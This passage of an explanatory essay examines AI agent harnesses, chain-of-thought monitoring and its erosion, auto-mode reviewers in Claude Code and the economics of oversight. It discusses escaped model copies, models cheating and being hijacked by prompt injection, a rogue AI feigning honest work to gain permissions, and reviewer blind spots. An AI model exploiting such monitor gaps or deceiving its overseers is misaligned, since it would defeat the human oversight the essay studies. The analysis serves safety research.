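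*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, includes figures that allow a rough comparison between the effect of the model and that of the harness, the software around it. On a software-repair test, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 23.2% in one harness and 38.8% in another. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, scored 77.6% in an open-source harness and 80.9% in Anthropic's own, so the gap between harnesses had shrunk from about 16 points to about 3. Replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Opus 4.5 in the same simple harness raised the score from 52.8% to 76.8%.

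These results are measured in percentage points, not training compute, and high scores leave less room for improvement. Still, Davidson and colleagues seem to have been right that a finished model can often do much more than its first tests show, as ARC-AGI-3 demonstrated again in 2026. Their estimate is less useful for predicting how much an elaborate harness improves a leading model's programming, where the extra gain is now usually small. Companies have trained much of what earlier harnesses supplied into the weights.

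### How abilities move into the weights

Step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique. In 2022 researchers found that models solved more maths problems when prompted to think step by step. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason before answering, even without such a prompt. Tool use also moved from prompts into training. Early agents needed long prompts with examples of how to request a tool, but developers now train models on many tool requests. Context management is moving from software into the model too. Anthropic's context resets became unnecessary with Opus 4.5, and OpenAI trains its models on long conversations that software has compacted.

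Much of this training is reinforcement learning inside a harness. For a programming agent, a common version works like this:

1. The model tries to fix the same fault several times, using the harness's tools.
2. Software runs tests on each attempt and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes or 0 if it fails.
3. The software compares each reward with the average for that task. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success scores 0.75 above it and each failure 0.25 below it.
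4. The software adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write what it wrote in the successful attempts, and less likely to write what it wrote in the others.

Suppose the harness reminds the model to run the tests before it finishes. If attempts that follow this reminder succeed more often, training makes the model more likely to run the tests, without an engineer having to copy the instruction into the weights. The model may then keep running them when the reminder is gone.

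In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested whether written advice could move into the weights in this way. During training, they gave a model with 9 billion weights advice on when and why particular repair methods work. They then removed the advice and tested the model on new tasks. It solved 38.3% on average, compared with 35.3% for a model trained without advice.

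When the advice nearly gave away the answer, the model succeeded more often in training but solved only 32.7% of the new tasks, fewer than if it had received no advice. The advice let it skip steps such as finding the faulty code, so it got less practice at them.

Tang and colleagues also let GPT-5.6 Sol write new tools for the smaller model while the smaller model trained. One tool ran the relevant tests automatically whenever the model prepared a fix. With both the advice and the new tools, the trained model solved 44.9% of tasks. Removing the tools lowered its score by up to 7.7 points, so that part of the improvement was not in the weights. A larger model might have needed the tools less.

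### Why training can tie a model to its harness

A model that trains in only one harness also learns that harness's peculiarities. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes three ways this happens. The model may learn one format for requesting tools and make mistakes in another. It may depend on the order in which the harness arranges the history. It may also depend on the harness's signals for when to reflect or stop, and plan badly without them.

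A model can perform much worse outside the harness it trained in. Models in *Orchard* (2026) fixed 53.5% to 57.9% of faults when using their training harness, but only 19.0% to 28.0% when using a different one. If an escaped copy of such a model had to use a different harness, its success rate would fall by more than half.

Companies can reduce this dependence by training in several harnesses. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), a model that trained in one harness improved by 4.6 points in Codex, which it had never used. A model that trained in three harnesses, including Codex, improved by 20.3 points there. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) derives many small harnesses from one simple loop, so that the model learns methods that also work in unfamiliar harnesses.

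A developer that sells a model to other software companies has a commercial reason to make the model's abilities portable, so that it works in all their products. A developer that also sells its own harness may prefer a model that fits that harness closely, because customers who like the combination will find it harder to switch to a rival. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mix of both approaches. The developers first trained their models on examples from several outside harnesses, then ran reinforcement learning in the harness they ship to customers.

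Leading models seem to keep their abilities when moved to a different harness, at least for programming. On the hardest tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 did as well in two harnesses from outside Anthropic as in Claude Code. Dependence on its old harness also wouldn't hold back an escaped copy for long if someone could imitate that harness, and software that translates one tool format into another is not hard to write.

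### Is ability in the harness safer?

There is a good case for keeping some abilities outside the weights. Engineers can read a harness's code and log every use of a tool. If a tool turns out to be dangerous, the company can remove it from every customer's agent in minutes. Removing a skill from the weights requires more training, which may damage other skills and doesn't change copies of the weights that have already left the company.

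A company could use this deliberately, for example by keeping a database of unpatched security flaws on its own servers and letting only approved customers' agents search it. Someone who stole the model would not get the database, although the model might still be good enough at programming to find some of the flaws itself.

This protection is weak when the component is ordinary code. A useful harness can be 100 lines long, and Nadgir and colleagues note that OpenCode and CORE-Agent are open source, like Codex. Claude Code is proprietary, but that matters little if Anthropic's models work just as well without it.

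A capable model can also write tools it lacks. In one ARC-AGI-3 experiment that allowed it to run code, GPT-6 Astra built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added others for fighting, predicting where patrols would go, and checking its predictions against what happened. The experiment shows that removing a few specialised tools might delay a model only briefly. It doesn't show that the model could set itself up on a stolen server, because ARC Prize had given it a place to run the code.

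Ability that depends on the harness also makes safety testing harder. Anyone who saw only GPT-5.6 Sol's official score on ARC-AGI-3 would have badly underestimated the model. A company might release a model because it failed a dangerous task in a plain harness, and a customer might later find two settings that let it succeed. If the weights are public, nobody can withdraw the model. Testers can reduce this risk by trying several harnesses, including the one the developer used in training.

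### Code, private data and access rights

Private data is harder to replace than code because it records facts about particular people and businesses. An escaped copy of an agent couldn't use programming skill to work out which suppliers had agreed to wait for their money. Letta expects agents' stored memories to become more valuable than the weights, partly because an agent can keep its notes when its owner changes models. Letta sells memory software, so it has an interest in this being true, but the prediction is plausible for an agent that has spent years in one job.

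Notes are also small. A million words of plain English take up about six megabytes, while the compressed weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up 1.4 terabytes, over 200,000 times as much. An AI that could smuggle out its own weights would have little trouble adding its notes, unless the company kept the notes where the AI couldn't reach them or noticed the AI reading far more than its work required.

Access rights are different because somebody else has to keep honouring them. A copied password works only until its owner changes it, and a bank can close an account even if a thief knows all its details. To regain access, an escaped copy would have to break in again, deceive someone or earn money under a false identity. Writing a better harness might help it do those things, but wouldn't make the bank accept its instructions.

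An AI that stayed on its owner's servers and pretended to work honestly would keep its data and permissions, and its employer might give it more permissions as it became more useful. The furniture company's agent might start with permission to prepare payments and later get permission to send them. The company could limit the damage by giving the agent access to only one account with a small balance, or by requiring a person to approve any payment to a new supplier.

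## What happens to weaknesses that only safety depends on?

If a person has to approve every payment an agent makes, the agent is safer but slower, and customers pay for speed. Several other limits on today's agents also help people oversee them but do little for customers. Commercial pressure is making agents' reasoning less readable and human approval less common. It has had little effect on the freezing of a model's weights at release or on the flaws that all copies of a model share, because changing either would be expensive. Businesses do pay for some oversight, such as logs and permissions, mainly to protect themselves from accidents.

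### Why models think in text

A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of work before producing each token. To do more, it can write down an intermediate result and read it back as input for the next step. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares this to jotting down your working on a hard maths problem. Researchers call these notes the chain of thought.

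Suppose a model has 100 layers, each of which can do one step, and a problem takes 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before. The model needs at least ten passes through its layers, so it has to write something down at least nine times. Software or people can check those notes for signs of trouble.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why the notes can reveal what a model is planning. The model needs them for hard tasks, and it often writes them for easier tasks even when it doesn't need to. The first reason provides a much better safeguard, because further training could stop a model from writing notes it doesn't need. The notes can be surprisingly explicit. Models that were about to cheat have written "Let's hack", and hijacked models have explained that they were moving money because a website told them to. Training usually rewards only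 the final answer, so it does little to discourage models from writing such things in their notes.

But text is a narrow channel. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most:

log₂(131,072) = 17 bits

An internal state of 4,096 numbers, with 16 bits each, can hold up to:

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

That is nearly 3,900 times as much. If a model could feed its internal state into the next round of thinking, instead of reducing it to one token, it might need far fewer rounds. The gain would be much less than 3,900-fold, because the internal state probably contains a lot of repetition and noise, and a model already has access to some of its earlier states. But even a modest gain would save money. Researchers call reasoning passed along this way "neuralese", and people can't read it.

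Companies could also lose readable reasoning without changing the design. Korbak and colleagues warn that heavy reinforcement learning may make the notes drift from ordinary English. A company that rewards shorter reasoning to save computing power may teach the model to skip steps that a monitor needs. If it penalises notes that look bad, the model may learn to write better-looking notes without changing its behaviour.

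The paper, whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommends that developers measure how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. A developer could still choose an unreadable design if it documented the decision.

### OpenAI's Astra

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used a technique called recurrent depth in Astra. A model built this way passes its internal state through some of the same layers more than once before it writes anything. It can therefore do more thinking without writing it down, and a smaller, cheaper model can perform better. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) notes that many businesses were complaining about the cost of the most advanced models.

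OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". In the example above, doubling the depth from 100 layers to 200 would reduce the minimum number of notes from nine to four, so a monitor would still have something to read. Pachocki also said that strengthening this kind of monitoring was a core goal of OpenAI's research, and promised to publish more about Astra's design. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper.

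Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". His statement overstates what the industry had agreed to, at least in the 2025 paper. But Pachocki's reply commits OpenAI to very little, because it describes only one model and sets no limit for the next. Several experts told Kahn they were less worried about Astra than about rivals copying the technique and taking it further. After three doublings, the model in the example would need to write only one note.

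OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their notes as they become more intelligent. Models that are better at predicting text can solve more problems without notes, and reinforcement learning can give them more control over what the notes contain. So a company that avoided recurrent depth could still lose some readability as its models improve. Testing at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) supports OpenAI's conclusion. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than expected.

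Companies do have their own reasons to keep the notes readable. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face's computer systems. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' notes was one of the only ways to work out what had happened. OpenAI has since said it is investing heavily in monitoring them in real time. But with every new model, a company weighs readable notes against lower costs and better performance, and the benefits of readability are obvious only after something goes wrong.

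Researchers have suggested ways to slow the loss or make up for it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes using a language model to score notes for legibility (whether a reader can follow them) and coverage (whether they include the reasoning behind the answer). The scoring takes little enough compute to repeat for every new model. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training a second model to translate unreadable reasoning into text, though people would then have to check whether the translation was accurate.

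### Tests that assume the model won't change

A developer's tests before release describe the model customers use only if the model then stays the same. Frozen weights keep it roughly the same. An agent's notes can change its behaviour, but people can read them, and deleting them restores the system that the developer tested.

Agents that learn after release may not have this advantage. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts for AISI. Their paper, *Loss of Oversight*, warns that future systems may store memories in forms that people can't easily read, or keep updating their weights between sessions.

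Cursor's five-hour training cycle shows how quickly the versions could add up. A company that released a new version after every cycle would release about 1,750 a year. Suppose each had a one in 1,000 chance of introducing a dangerous behaviour that the company's tests missed. The chance of this happening at least once in a year would be:

1 − 0.999^1,750 ≈ 83%

With four releases a year, it would be only 0.4%. The comparison is a little unfair, since a major new model changes far more than a five-hour update and is more likely to behave unexpectedly. But a company can spend weeks testing the new model.

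Gradual changes are also hard to detect. If a model misbehaves on 1% of prompts, it will fail about ten in a test of 1,000, and chance alone will often move that number by three or so. Nobody would notice an update that raised the rate to 1.1%. Fifty updates that each added 0.1 percentage points would raise it to 6%, and a company that compared each version only with the one before might never see the problem.

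To replace the assurance that frozen weights give, a company would need to do several things:

1. Limit which weights an update can change, for instance by putting everything new in an adapter that engineers can remove.
2. Test every version automatically, and compare it with the last version that people tested thoroughly.
3. Repeat the thorough tests once the model has changed by a set amount.
4. Save every version and the data that produced it, so that investigators can examine the one that caused an incident.
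5. Monitor what the agent does in use, because the tests will miss some problems.

This would be affordable for one shared model, but much less affordable if every customer had different weights. With 10,000 customers, nightly updates and tests that cost $20 per update, the automatic tests alone would cost $73 million a year. Companies would pay for some of this anyway to avoid selling an agent that has become worse at its job, which is why Cursor already checks its updates. But tests designed to find lost skills may miss dangerous new behaviour.

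For now, commercial pressure helps keep weights frozen. Updating weights is difficult, and businesses that build a product on a model want it to behave the same way next month. But they also want agents that learn the job, and most will probably choose such agents if learning becomes cheap and reliable.

### Copies that fail alike

All copies of a model share its flaws, which helps both defenders and attackers. Different models share some flaws too. In Gray Swan's contest on indirect prompt injection, the attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on competing models.

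Shared flaws matter most when one AI checks another. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in 1% of tasks, and a reviewer misses 10% of harmful actions. If their failures are independent, harm gets through in:

0.01 × 0.10 = 0.1% of tasks

If the reviewer fails in exactly the cases where the agent does, harm gets through in 1% of tasks, the same rate as with no reviewer.

In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, one Claude model checks another in place of human approval. As a precaution against shared mistakes, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Withholding the explanations can't remove flaws that both models acquired in training.

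Customers' demand for personalised agents has so far done little to make the copies more varied, because personalisation mostly means giving the same weights different notes. Similarly, a customer using auto mode can tell the reviewer which servers to trust and which actions to block, but the reviewer's instructions for judging what an action does and whether the user agreed to it are the same for every customer.

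In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had given permission. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't give an agent permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A longer list of trusted servers wouldn't correct this kind of mistake.

Giving each customer an adapter would add some variety, but all customers would still share the original weights, and serving everyone without adapters is even cheaper. A business could get more variety by using one developer's model to do the work and another's to check it, but the results of the attack contest suggest that the two models would still fail in many of the same cases.

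### Approving every action

Claude Code originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file, and users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them. They were evidently willing to say no, but a session can contain hundreds of small requests, and many people had stopped reading them. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

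People also give agents more freedom as they get used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

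The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Across the wider range of agents that use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, 73% of actions appeared to have some human involvement. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, where mistakes may be harder to spot.

Businesses have a clear reason to want fewer requests. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, explains that human review becomes the bottleneck when agents work for hours or in parallel. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its plans for individuals and small teams. It works roughly like this:

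1. Actions that can't change anything, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without review.
2. For everything else, the reviewing model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the answer is to block, the model reasons through the case and decides again.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

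In an early test on 10,000 real actions, this process wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Anthropic says business users who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes.

Anthropic also tested whether people were better reviewers. A research firm hired 1,053 paid testers and changed the text of one permission request in each session to show a clearly dangerous command. The table shows how many of these commands the testers and auto mode blocked.

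| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests. They caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding a tester to auto mode would have reduced the share that got through only from 11.0% to 10.4%. People might take more care with their own projects, but the constant requests were a much weaker safeguard than they appeared, and Anthropic gave up little by replacing them.

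Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, wants more independent evidence about the replacement and doubts that any version could stop an agent from installing a malicious program that looks like part of the job. An early version missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic tuned the reviewer to catch overeager agents and honest mistakes, because those were the failures it had examples of. The reviewer would also block an obviously destructive command from a rogue AI, but it might miss a plan whose steps each look harmless.

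Human approval would be more useful if agents asked for it less often. Users do think about agents' plans. Anthropic also estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, so a person who approved only irreversible actions would see about eight requests for every 1,000 actions, few enough to read properly.

### Who pays for logs, permissions and off switches?

Large businesses have kept more control over their agents than individual users have. Anthropic initially made auto mode optional for these businesses so that their administrators could review it, but planned to make it the default for them too. Administrators can turn it off for a whole organisation, or list actions that the agent must never take, even if an employee asks. The separate credentials of OpenAI's Dots for employers serve the same purpose. Anthropic found that 80% of actions came from agents with at least one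 safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

Demand has produced these controls because the buyer suffers if an agent deletes a database, and because the buyer can easily check whether a product has them. The same controls would hinder a rogue AI still working inside the company, but not a stolen copy of the AI.

Insurers and auditors could add to this demand, but only for some features. An auditor who wants to know who authorised a payment needs a log of actions, but usually not the model's private reasoning. An insurer cares about losses it would have to cover. Suppose it covers an agent with a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million accident. Controls that halved the chance would save the insurer $50,000 a year on average, so it might insist on them or charge less to customers who had them.

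Suppose the agent also has a one in a million chance each year of causing a $100 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million a year. But an insurer with $10 billion can't pay out more than that, so its expected loss is only $10,000 a year. It has almost no reason to pay for safeguards against the worst outcomes.

Governments can require features that no buyer would pay for, as they did with circuit breakers on stock exchanges. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires automatic logs and a way for people to stop the system, but only for uses that the law classes as high-risk, such as hiring. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes work with companies on shared standards and adds that the institute isn't seeking to mandate requirements.

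Readable reasoning has the least commercial support. Customers of the leading companies often can't see a model's full reasoning, so they can't compare products on it. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI which people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that developers shouldn't accept this in exchange for greater ability. If only one developer followed this advice, it might lose business to a cheaper rival. A rule could instead require every developer to measure and publish how much its models can do without written reasoning. This would cost each developer little, and the results would show whether the next Astra could do more without written reasoning than the last.
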